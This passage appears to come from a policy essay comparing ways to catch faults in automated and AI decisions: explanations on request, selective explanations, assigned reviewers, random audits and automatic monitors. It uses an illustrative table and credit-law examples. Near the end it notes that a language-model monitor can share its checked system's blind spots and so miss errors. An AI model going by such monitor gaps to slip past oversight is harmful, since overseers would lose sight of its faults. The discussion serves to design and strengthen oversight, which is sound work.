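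Collective action could make oversight depend less on unusually determined individuals. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Act is now on the list of laws under which consumer organisations can bring representative actions. An organisation can collect explanations from many people and look for a pattern that none of them could see alone, but it still needs people who have asked for explanations, or some other source of evidence.

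#### Reasons, or a notice of the right to ask

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an applicant either to state its reasons automatically or to tell the applicant about the right to a statement of reasons, as the Federal Reserve Board (2011) explained in a rule notice. Under the regulation published by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, an applicant has 60 days to ask for the reasons, and the lender must then provide specific ones within 30 days. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002—Sample Notification Forms*, a copy of the rules checked in August 2026, still includes a sample notice for lenders that give reasons only on request.

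A lender must be able to give reasons whether it sends them to every applicant it refuses or only to those who ask, so it should prepare them about as carefully in both cases. But if it refuses 1,000 applicants and 15% ask, only 150 get reasons under the second option. The other 850 lose a chance to notice if the lender has mixed up their records with somebody else's.

The second option made more sense when an employee had to write each statement by hand. A lender that scores applications by computer can usually produce the reasons at the same time as the decision, so it saves little by waiting for a request. Its records of these requests would be a good measure of how often people ask for an explanation when the outcome matters to them.

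### Other ways to find faults

Companies and regulators can look for faults without waiting for users to ask. The table compares the effort involved for a hypothetical system that produces a million outputs, of which 10,000 are wrong. In this example, staff take two minutes to review an output and recognise half of the faults they see. The figures depend on these assumptions and a few others given below the table, so they illustrate the trade-offs and don't predict how any real system would perform.

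| Arrangement | Outputs staff review | Staff hours | Wrong outputs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation on request | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Explanation shown when the system is uncertain | 0 | 0 | 325 |
| Random audit of 5% of outputs | 50,000 | 1,667 | 250 |
| Reviewers assigned to every output | 1,000,000 | 33,333 | 5,000 |
| Automatic monitor, with staff reviewing what it flags | 27,800 | 927 | 4,000 |

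#### Showing explanations selectively

A system can show an explanation automatically when the stakes are high or it is uncertain, and otherwise show one only when the user clicks a button. The table is based on the assumptions that the system is uncertain about half of its wrong outputs and that half of users read an explanation that appears automatically. Users then report 5% of the wrong outputs the system is uncertain about, and still report 1.5% of its other wrong outputs.

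*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* applies the same principle to contracts. It proposes that sellers should be able to enforce unexpected, unfavourable terms only if they disclose them in a standard warning box. To prevent overuse of the box, sellers would have to leave out terms that buyers expect and list the rest in order of importance. A chatbot could likewise explain only answers that rest on one weak source or contradict what the user said earlier.

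This design costs the company little, but it interrupts users, who may stop reading the explanations if they appear too often, as happened with many students in the tutoring experiment. It also fails when the system is confidently wrong. It will help most if the explanation contains something the user can check.

#### Assigned reviewers

An organisation can make checking somebody's job. Reviewers don't need to be surprised or curious before they look, and if they check outputs before anyone acts on them, they can stop a fault that occurs only once. This arrangement catches the most faults of any in the table, but reviewing all one million outputs would take about 19 full-time employees. Reviewing only the most serious 1% would take 333 hours, so it makes sense to reserve reviewers for decisions such as refusing benefits or changing a patient's treatment.

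Assigning people to check a system doesn't guarantee that they'll do it carefully. The students in the life-support simulation skipped many readings despite instructions to cross-check. Reviewers who depend on the system's own explanation may also come to agree with it. They need other evidence, enough time, and pay that doesn't reward them for approving whatever the system recommends.

#### Sampled audits

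A random audit takes far less work than full review because it checks only a sample of outputs. In the example, it misses 97.5% of the wrong ones and usually catches the rest only after someone has acted on them. It is most useful for finding repeated faults and estimating how often the system is wrong. Auditors can also compare how the system treats different groups, which individuals can't do through separate requests for explanations.

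Auditors may have to read private conversations or medical records, so an organisation has to remove identifying details or restrict who can do the audit. Auditors also need to know the right answer, and for some outputs, such as a prediction that a borrower will default, nobody will know it for years.

#### Automatic monitoring

Software can check every output and pass the suspicious ones to staff. In the table, the monitor flags 80% of wrong outputs and 2% of right ones, so staff receive 8,000 real faults and 19,800 false alarms. They still find 16 times as many faults as the random audit does, in just over half the time.

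A much worse monitor would still be useful. If it flagged only 20% of wrong outputs, with the same number of false alarms, staff would find 1,000 faults in 727 hours. Reviewers find more faults per hour by starting with flagged outputs, as long as those are wrong more often than outputs in general. The drawbacks are the expense of building and running the monitor and the risk that staff begin to dismiss its warnings because most are false.

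A monitor can share the blind spots of the system it checks, especially if both are language models trained on similar data. For example, both might accept the same false date for a treaty. Staff who review only flagged outputs would never see the error, so even an organisation with a good monitor needs to audit a small random sample of the outputs the monitor doesn't flag.

Neither the monitor nor the auditors will know everything about the person a decision concerns. A borrower knows that they spent their two years out of work in a training programme, and a patient knows which medicines they actually take. If a decision depends on facts like these, the organisation can send the explanation with the decision and ask the person to correct any errors, instead of waiting for a request.
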